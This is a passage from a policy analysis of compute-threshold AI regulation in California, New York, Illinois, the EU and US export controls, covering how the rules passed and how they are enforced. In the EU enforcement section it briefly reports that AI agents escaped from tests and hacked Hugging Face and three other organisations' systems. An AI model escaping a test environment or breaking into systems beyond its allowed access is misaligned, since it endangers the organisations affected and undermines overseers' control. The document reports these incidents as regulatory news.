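| Release of a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk was unreasonable | Not prohibited |
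| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audit | Required from 2026 | Not required |
| Checks on cloud customers | Required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, for harmful violations, plus damages | $1 million per violation |
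| New supervisory board | Nine members | None |

SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish information. A large developer must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model. In *What They Are Saying*, Senator Scott Wiener's office stresses that the bill creates no new liability for harm caused by AI. The office also says that the bill writes into law voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made.

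That made the law much less burdensome for the companies it covered. Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 before the final vote. A company that already publishes a safety plan loses little when the law requires one, and the law also binds competitors that might otherwise have dropped theirs.

Newsom also had the evidence he had asked for, in a June 2025 report by the experts he appointed after the veto. The report recommended that government "trust, but verify" what AI companies say about their safety work, but it did not endorse a particular bill. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the group's three leaders. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that Wiener may have taken the report as the go-ahead to add safety disclosures to SB 53, which he did within weeks.

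Wiener still had to give up a requirement for outside audits, which an earlier draft would have imposed from 2030, according to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly. The state senate gave its final approval by 29 votes to 8, as LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records.

The two bills are unusually similar cases because they had the same state, governor, author and compute threshold. The threshold therefore can't explain why the results differed. A change in public opinion is also an unlikely explanation, because public concern about AI had not clearly grown between the two decisions.

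That leaves the lighter duties, the weaker opposition from companies and the expert report. We can't separate their effects, because all three changed together and partly caused one another. Companies objected less because the duties were lighter, and the duties were lighter partly because the report emphasised transparency. Newsom's two decisions seem consistent with Heim and Koessler's advice that a crude measure should trigger only light duties, but he may just have been waiting for the main companies to stop objecting.

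### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a cost condition much like the one in SB 1047. The New York State Senate's text of that version covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and had a computing cost above $100 million. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a smaller model could also count if its developer had spent at least $5 million on "distilling" it, which means training it using a larger model's abilities.

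Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but amendments replaced its text a few months later. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended act defines a large developer by revenue above $500 million instead of by computing costs. The maximum penalties fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

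The current text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* relies more on compute than before to decide which models count as frontier models. A frontier model is now a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and distilled models no longer have a separate way to qualify. A developer's revenue matters only once the developer has crossed the compute threshold.

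The amended act is still somewhat stricter than California's law. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, and large developers must register with a new state office and pay its costs. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Illinois went further by bringing back outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require a yearly audit by an independent third party. In the version the state senate passed (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), audits start in 2028. Developers may not tie auditors' pay to their findings, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

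The bill passed 52 to 5 in the senate and 110 to 0 in the house, according to Anintent, a blog that cites NBC News. Democrats held 40 seats in the senate and 78 in the house, so at least 12 Republicans in the senate and 32 in the house must have voted for it. According to the news aggregator Particle News, OpenAI and Anthropic backed the bill, while trade groups warned about liability and harm to open-source work.

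Newspaper readers could easily have missed how the law selects models. The Daily Herald, in the Chicago suburbs, reported that the law covered models trained with "massive computing power" that generate more than $500 million a year. But the revenue condition applies to the developer and its affiliates, not the model.

These are the tests in each rule:

| Rule | Training compute | Money condition | Outcome |
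|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 (10^23 for biological models) | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | None | In force |
| SB 1047 | More than 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed September 2024 |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for heavier duties | In force |
| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for heavier duties | Takes effect January 2027 |
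| SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for heavier duties | Signed July 2026 |

The three state laws therefore have two levels of requirements. Suppose a new company raises $2 billion from investors and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, but has only $50 million in revenue. In California, it must publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need a public safety plan. It also doesn't face the $1 million penalty, which applies only to large developers. New York's civil penalties also apply only to large developers.

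For a company that is large enough, $1 million is at most 0.2% of its yearly revenue.

The revenue condition will probably become more important. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but projections put the number at about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If those projections are right, the rules will rely heavily on revenue to separate the leading developers from the rest.

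Each year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, but the legislature decides whether to act. The department has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that a definition will cover them, and whether outsiders can check this. Both criteria favour training compute over tests of a finished model's abilities.

### The fight over preemption

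Congress could override all three state laws with a federal law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Supporters tried again with the annual defence bill that autumn and failed.

The Senate vote shows that preemption without federal rules had very little support, but it doesn't measure support for compute thresholds. Some of the 99 senators wanted to protect state laws on child safety or the use of artists' voices, and others objected to deciding the matter in a budget bill.

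Trump then acted on his own, signing the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on December 11, 2025. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws that the administration considered burdensome. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so its effect depends on the courts and on whether states give in. Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois passed a stricter law the following spring.

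The states have left room for a federal law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it directs California officials to align their definitions with federal ones where this fits its purposes. The Illinois senate's version would let a developer comply by following federal rules, but only if those rules required audits at least as strict as the bill's.

### Political support now

Trump has resisted binding limits on AI, but his administration has become more involved in AI security. In June 2026 he signed *Executive Order 14409*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order directs agencies, working with the private sector, to protect government systems against AI-enabled attacks and to study how advanced models could be used in cyber operations.

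On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and has no legal force.

An accord like this needs no compute threshold, because it applies only to the companies that sign it. A threshold becomes useful when duties are compulsory and the government has to decide which other companies they cover, including ones that don't exist yet. Because of the accord, some politicians may see less need for a law, but it may also strengthen the case for one, since companies that have promised to accept auditors will find it harder to call an audit requirement unworkable.

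Some members of both parties in Congress want binding rules. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers submit models trained with more than 10^26 operations to a federal testing programme before release. DLA Piper (2026) describes a later bipartisan proposal, the Great American AI Act, which was still a discussion draft in July and would have large frontier developers hire federally licensed auditors.

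Bills that don't pass by early January 2027 lapse, so the new Democratic majorities will have to start the process again, though they can reuse ideas and text from earlier bills. They could, for example, reuse the compute threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which has a Republican sponsor.

The parties' positions are clearer in the states, where legislators have voted on actual thresholds. The Illinois votes show that many Republicans will support a threshold paired with transparency and audit duties. In California, where the senate had 30 Democrats and 10 Republicans, the final vote on SB 53 was closer to party lines. Surveys of politicians add little, because in the best recent one, Punchbowl News asked congressional staff which issues would matter to voters, not what they thought of any threshold.

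OpenAI has changed its position more than the other companies. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047 and said states should leave such risks to the federal government, but in 2026 it supported SB 315, an Illinois law with yearly audits. California and New York already had similar laws by then, so one more state added less to its costs. OpenAI's president was also funding Leading the Future, which wants federal law to override state rules. OpenAI's support for SB 315 is therefore better evidence that it can accept audits than that it wants states to regulate.

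### Did a lack of public support block these rules?

Four compute thresholds are now law, even though voters did not ask for them and pollsters did not ask voters about them. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 despite majority public support. These cases rule out the simple claim that compute rules fail because the public doesn't want them.

General support for AI regulation may still have helped by making laws safe to vote for, even if it didn't create pressure to pass them. An Illinois legislator who voted for SB 315 could be fairly sure that few constituents would object to safety duties for the largest AI companies. Not one of 110 house members voted against the bill, probably because they saw no advantage in opposing it.

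The six cases also don't rule out a weaker version of the claim. Newsom could veto SB 1047 at little risk because few voters cared strongly about it. In AIPI's July 2024 poll, about a third of voters were unsure whether he should sign it, and many of those who wanted him to had probably just heard of it. Thousands of angry phone calls might have changed his mind, but none of the six cases involved that kind of pressure, so we can't tell from them what it would achieve.

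Public attention could even have hurt SB 1047. It was the most visible of the state bills and the only one to fail, while SB 53 and SB 315 passed with less controversy. But SB 1047 also had the strictest duties, which would have provoked opposition and news coverage anyway. To separate the effects of attention and strictness, we would need a strict bill that drew little attention or a mild one that drew a lot, and these cases include neither.

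The American outcomes depended heavily on individual executives. Biden created a threshold by executive order and Trump removed it the same way, while Governors Newsom, Hochul and Pritzker each decided whether a bill became law. Public opinion could affect each decision only through how that executive expected voters to react. A change of president or governor may therefore matter more to a compute rule than a 10-point change in a poll.

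Four of the six proposed rules are law, but six cases are far too few to estimate how often such rules succeed. Even if the six were a random sample of independent attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 22% to 96%.

The six attempts are also not independent. SB 1047 took its compute threshold from Biden's order, SB 53 reused it, and New York and Illinois then copied much of SB 53's wording. Three governors signing nearly the same definition is closer to one success that spread than to three separate tests. The success rate also looks higher than it is because these six are the best-known attempts, and most bills that die in committee get too little notice to be counted.

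## Would a compute rule be enforced without public backing?

A compute rule can lose much of its force without anyone repealing it. After a legislature passes the rule, political support still matters at five points:

- Legislators set the regulator's budget, and with it the number of people who can check what developers report.
- Officials may have to write secondary rules before a duty has any practical effect, such as which figures companies must report and how often.
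- The regulator decides which cases to open, and against whom.
- Someone has to update the threshold as chips and training methods improve.
- A new government can repeal the rule or tell officials not to enforce it.

Few voters follow any of these decisions, so they are a good test of whether a rule needs the public behind it.

### Four months of enforcement in Europe

The EU's rules for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes powers that increase in steps. The AI Office, the part of the Commission in charge of these rules, can demand documents and information. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model and ask for the source code. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk or take the model off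 the European market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission calls informal talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for when talks are not enough. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. Some requests concerned security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Developers of models with systemic risk, the group the compute threshold is meant to identify, received extra questions.

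The first hard case arose just before the powers began. In July, agents running on OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. The Commission sent each company two requests for information and received their replies on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission has not fined anyone so far.

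The Commission usually moves at that pace. When similar duties for large online platforms began in August 2023, it opened proceedings against X within months but fined no platform in the first year, as Christoph notes.

The Commission may also have a weak legal case, because the AI Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If a court disagreed, the developer of a very large model could cause damage during testing without breaking the rules triggered by the model's size.

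Staffing is a clearer weakness. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 38 in the AI safety team. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The policy group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* reports that hiring has been difficult and that the safety team had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025.

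Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that the European Commission had learned of some AI incidents from the press. She said companies report incidents but sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

These months don't show whether the Commission would enforce the rules without public attention, because the incidents made headlines around the world. The August requests about training data are a better test, since few voters follow that subject. But publishers and artists follow it closely and have lobbied on it for years. No group of similar size has a commercial interest in whether a developer tests its model for cyberattack skills.

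### Delayed duties and a new ban

Other parts of the AI Act have been easier to postpone. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, delays the duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, lending and policing. Most of these duties now start in December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices start in August 2028. The official reasons are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the New York Times also blamed fears about competitiveness.

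The same law added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026. That day, the Commission used its separate powers over online platforms to question Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification" apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

Public attention may explain some of the difference, since the victims of faked nudes are easy to picture and few politicians would defend the apps. But a ban also needs less preparation than a testing regime. Christoph notes that the delay did not affect enforcement against developers of general-purpose models, so the round of deregulation that weakened a more familiar kind of AI rule left compute-based duties in place. This may be partly because those duties did not depend on 27 countries setting up their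 own authorities.

### A reporting rule with no final version

The American reporting rule failed at the implementation stage. In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed requiring regular reports to carry out President Biden's October 2023 order.

Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) describes the proposed rule, under which companies would have reported every quarter on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and on clusters with fast internal connections that could perform at least 10^20 operations per second. They would also have reported their plans for the next six months. A cluster at that threshold would have about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and could reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed. Officials would therefore have known from the cluster reports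 where a very large training run was possible, even if the company never declared one.

The proposal rested mainly on Biden's order and the Defense Production Act, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. President Trump revoked the order about four months after BIS published the proposal. BIS does not seem to have issued a final version, and it is unclear whether the department formally withdrew the proposal.

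BIS took more than ten months to get from the order to a draft, so a final rule would have needed the next president's support. Wide public support might not have saved the rule, because ending it didn't require a vote. The state laws are harder to end, since a governor can't cancel them alone.

### Chip controls

Both parties have supported chip export controls for years, and most voters favour them in polls. Their enforcement has still depended heavily on who is in charge.

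The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips in January 2025, during its last days. Companies had to meet its main requirements from May 15. BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls* reports that on May 13 the Trump administration told officials not to enforce them, although the rule had not been repealed. The Commerce Department drafted a replacement but withdrew it in March 2026. A former official told Freifeld (2026) of Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement inside the administration.

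Older controls stayed in force. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that penalties for breaking export rules rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*. The three large settlements that Mondaq lists concerned chipmaking equipment, chip design software and car electronics. They show that BIS can punish established companies with assets in the United States, but they are much weaker evidence that it can stop small traders from smuggling AI chips.

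Chip smuggling is well documented. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced guilty pleas by a Texas company and its owner over a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The total is much harder to measure. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist put the number of AI chips smuggled to China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a central estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all H100s in one cluster running at half speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in about 17 days, though smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers.

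BIS has fewer than 200 special agents, and Kessler told Congress that they have more cases and leads than they can handle. The administration has requested $450 million for BIS in 2027, up from $235 million, partly to hire 290 more agents, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. The administration did not need voters to demand this increase. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress each agent brings in three to ten times their cost in fines. Officials can also present the spending as a way to compete with China.

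Money doesn't determine which cases go ahead. The Commerce Department says that it began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. But the government did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until November 23, 2026, during a scandal over Nvidia chips. These dates appear in RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Atlantic and CBS.

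A week earlier, the Commerce Department had issued a rule to close a loophole in the chip controls. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Public attention seems to have sped up decisions that officials could have made earlier.

Political appointees also allegedly held cases back. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* quotes a source who said that cases "died inside Commerce", and reports that investigators turned to the FBI. These are insiders' claims, and the department's inspector general only began to review its oversight of advanced chips on November 20. The Atlantic also found that three or four BIS agents at a time, only about 2% of the total, had guarded Lutnick, which Commerce attributed to threats against him. The loss of up to 50 skilled employees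 in 18 months, which former officials described to CBS, probably did more damage.

### How a fixed threshold erodes

A threshold can also weaken while everyone obeys it. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so a model that would exceed the threshold today may fall below it in a few years. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it is

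C(t) = C(0) / r^t

The best-known estimate of r comes from Anson Ho and colleagues in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of 2.8 each year. Their 95% confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, or a factor of 5.3 to 1.8 per year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that found efficiency doubled every nine months, or grew by a factor of 2.5 per year.

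Threefold is therefore a reasonable central assumption. Ho and colleagues used data up to 2023, and progress may have sped up since, so it is worth repeating the calculation with a sixfold fall, slightly faster than the top of their range. The table follows a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today:

| Years from now | Compute needed if it falls threefold a year | Compute needed if it falls sixfold a year |
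|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The training compute needed for the capability would also fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations after about 25 months in the threefold case and 15 months in the sixfold case.

These rates are especially uncertain for dangerous abilities. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and the compute needed to reach a given level of skill at cyberattacks could fall at a different rate.

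To keep covering the same capability, legislators would have to lower the threshold by a factor of 27 in three years, or 216 in the sixfold case. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, a training run at the new threshold would cost about $2.6 million in the first case and $320,000 in the second, even if chips did not get any cheaper. Many start-ups could afford the first, and some university groups could afford the second. Opponents of SB 1047 warned about burdens on small start-ups that the bill did not cover, but that warning would be true of a threshold this low.

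American states could limit the opposition by continuing to impose the heavier duties only on companies above a set revenue, but a small company with a dangerous model would still not need a safety plan.

If a rule is instead meant to cover only the leading models of the day, its threshold has to rise, because developers also use more compute each year. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, training compute for notable and frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that rate, a threshold that tracked the leading models would be 64 to 125 times as high after three years.

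There is a case for rules that follow the leading developers, because those developers usually reach a dangerous ability first. What regulators learn from their models can help others prepare before the ability spreads to smaller developers. This works for dangers society can defend against in time, such as a type of cyberattack that better software can block. It works less well for models that help with biological weapons, because defences may take much longer to develop.

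Raising the compute threshold is politically much easier than lowering it. Companies will ask for a higher threshold because it frees some of them from duties. A lower one imposes duties on companies that had none, and it benefits members of the public, most of whom don't know the threshold exists. Without outside pressure, legislators will probably raise the threshold or leave it alone.

### Does enforcement fade with attention?

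In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs gave the classic account of how the public loses interest in a problem. In his "issue-attention cycle", experts worry about a problem before most people notice it. A dramatic event then alarms the public, and people confidently demand action. Next, they realise what they would have to give up to solve the problem, and many become discouraged, bored or unwilling to think about it. Interest declines, and another issue takes its place. The thermostat effect would reduce demand for AI rules even earlier, once voters believed that a law had dealt with the problem.

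Downs observed that agencies and programmes created during the alarm usually survive after attention moves on and continue to have some effect. Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) examines whether reforms last in this way by following several American ones after Congress passed them.

The celebrated Tax Reform Act of 1986 lowered tax rates and removed many special exemptions, but Congress soon started adding exemptions again. No organised group had a strong interest in keeping the tax code simple, and the committees that granted exemptions kept their power. Airline deregulation was much more durable. Congress abolished the agency that had set fares and routes, and airlines built their businesses around the new freedom, so going back would have been very expensive. Patashnik argues that reforms last when they change institutions and give powerful groups a reason to defend them.

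By that standard, a rule that only requires companies to send figures to an agency is fragile. Biden's reporting rule had given no one a reason to defend it when Trump revoked the order behind it. The Illinois law should be more durable, because firms will earn money from the yearly audits it requires. Developers that have paid for safety staff and audits may also want their competitors to face the same costs. These interests don't protect the threshold itself, since auditors can keep their business even if the threshold covers only five companies.

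Organised groups can also do some of the monitoring that the public does not. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November several of these groups and two members of the European Parliament sent a letter urging EU leaders to enforce the model rules fully. The Commission also has a secure channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). However, such letters and whistleblower reports cannot force officials to act.

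The record only partly supports the argument that enforcement decays without public backing. Export penalties rose about twentyfold without any public campaign for them, and the EU started its first requests on time. But the difficult decisions, about Megaspeed, OpenAI and Anthropic, came or are expected after embarrassing news. No compute threshold has been in force through a long period of public indifference, so the argument has not yet been fully tested.

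### Few companies, large machines

The opposing argument is that compute rules hardly need public support, because they apply to few companies and large training runs are hard to hide. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that the AI Office should focus its limited staff on the few providers with the most capable models. With 38 people and perhaps ten such companies, the safety team would have almost four people for each.

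The same concentration gives each company more reason to resist. A bakery rarely challenges a hygiene rule in court, but a developer facing a fine of 3% of its revenue can pay for years of litigation. Its government may also help. After the EU announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, Trump warned that the bloc would pay "a very big price". The Commission might want visible public support in Europe before ordering an American company to withdraw a model.

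Large clusters are hard to hide, but a regulator also needs to know what they are used for. The same cluster can be used to train one huge model, train several smaller ones or answer users' questions, and its electricity use does not reliably show how much computation went into a particular model. Officials depend on the developer's figures or a cloud company's records for that. The November letter noted that the most demanding European duties depend on what developers declare, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute use.

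The advantage of compute rules is real for the largest models of the day, but it also doesn't last for any particular level of danger, because the compute needed to reach a given capability falls over time. In the Commission's example, 25,000 H100s need about 94 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, then after three years about 930 of the same chips could produce an equally capable model in that time. If it falls sixfold each year, about 120 chips could, and a cluster of that size fits in an ordinary server room.

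The argument fails for chip controls, because enforcing them means tracking large numbers of small, valuable chips through many countries and intermediaries. That takes far more investigators than checking the training figures of a few known companies.

A training compute threshold with reporting duties could probably survive with little public interest, as long as the government in office did not oppose it. But punishing a leading developer or lowering the threshold creates determined opponents, so officials will need a president, a legislature or a commission willing to back them. Public support is one of the few things that could make backing those officials politically safer than giving in to their opponents.

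### The price of enforcement

No published poll appears to ask whether people would pay higher taxes, or accept cuts elsewhere, to enforce AI rules. The sums are small. The requested increase in BIS's whole budget is $215 million, or about 63 cents per American. If each of Pour Demain's 160 supervisors cost €150,000 a year, the total would be €24 million, or about 5 cents per EU resident. Hardly any voter would notice either amount, so a lack of money for enforcement would mainly reflect legislators' priorities.

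People could lose much more from slower AI progress, which pollsters have asked about only in general terms. Most Americans in the Gallup and Reuters/Ipsos surveys accepted slower AI development for the sake of safety. Neither pollster told respondents how long the delay would be or what they would lose by it. Someone who would happily wait two extra months for a better chatbot might object to waiting two extra years for a cancer drug, and many Americans expect AI to produce medical breakthroughs. Downs argues that support tends to weaken when people discover such sacrifices, and existing polls don't measure how much would remain.
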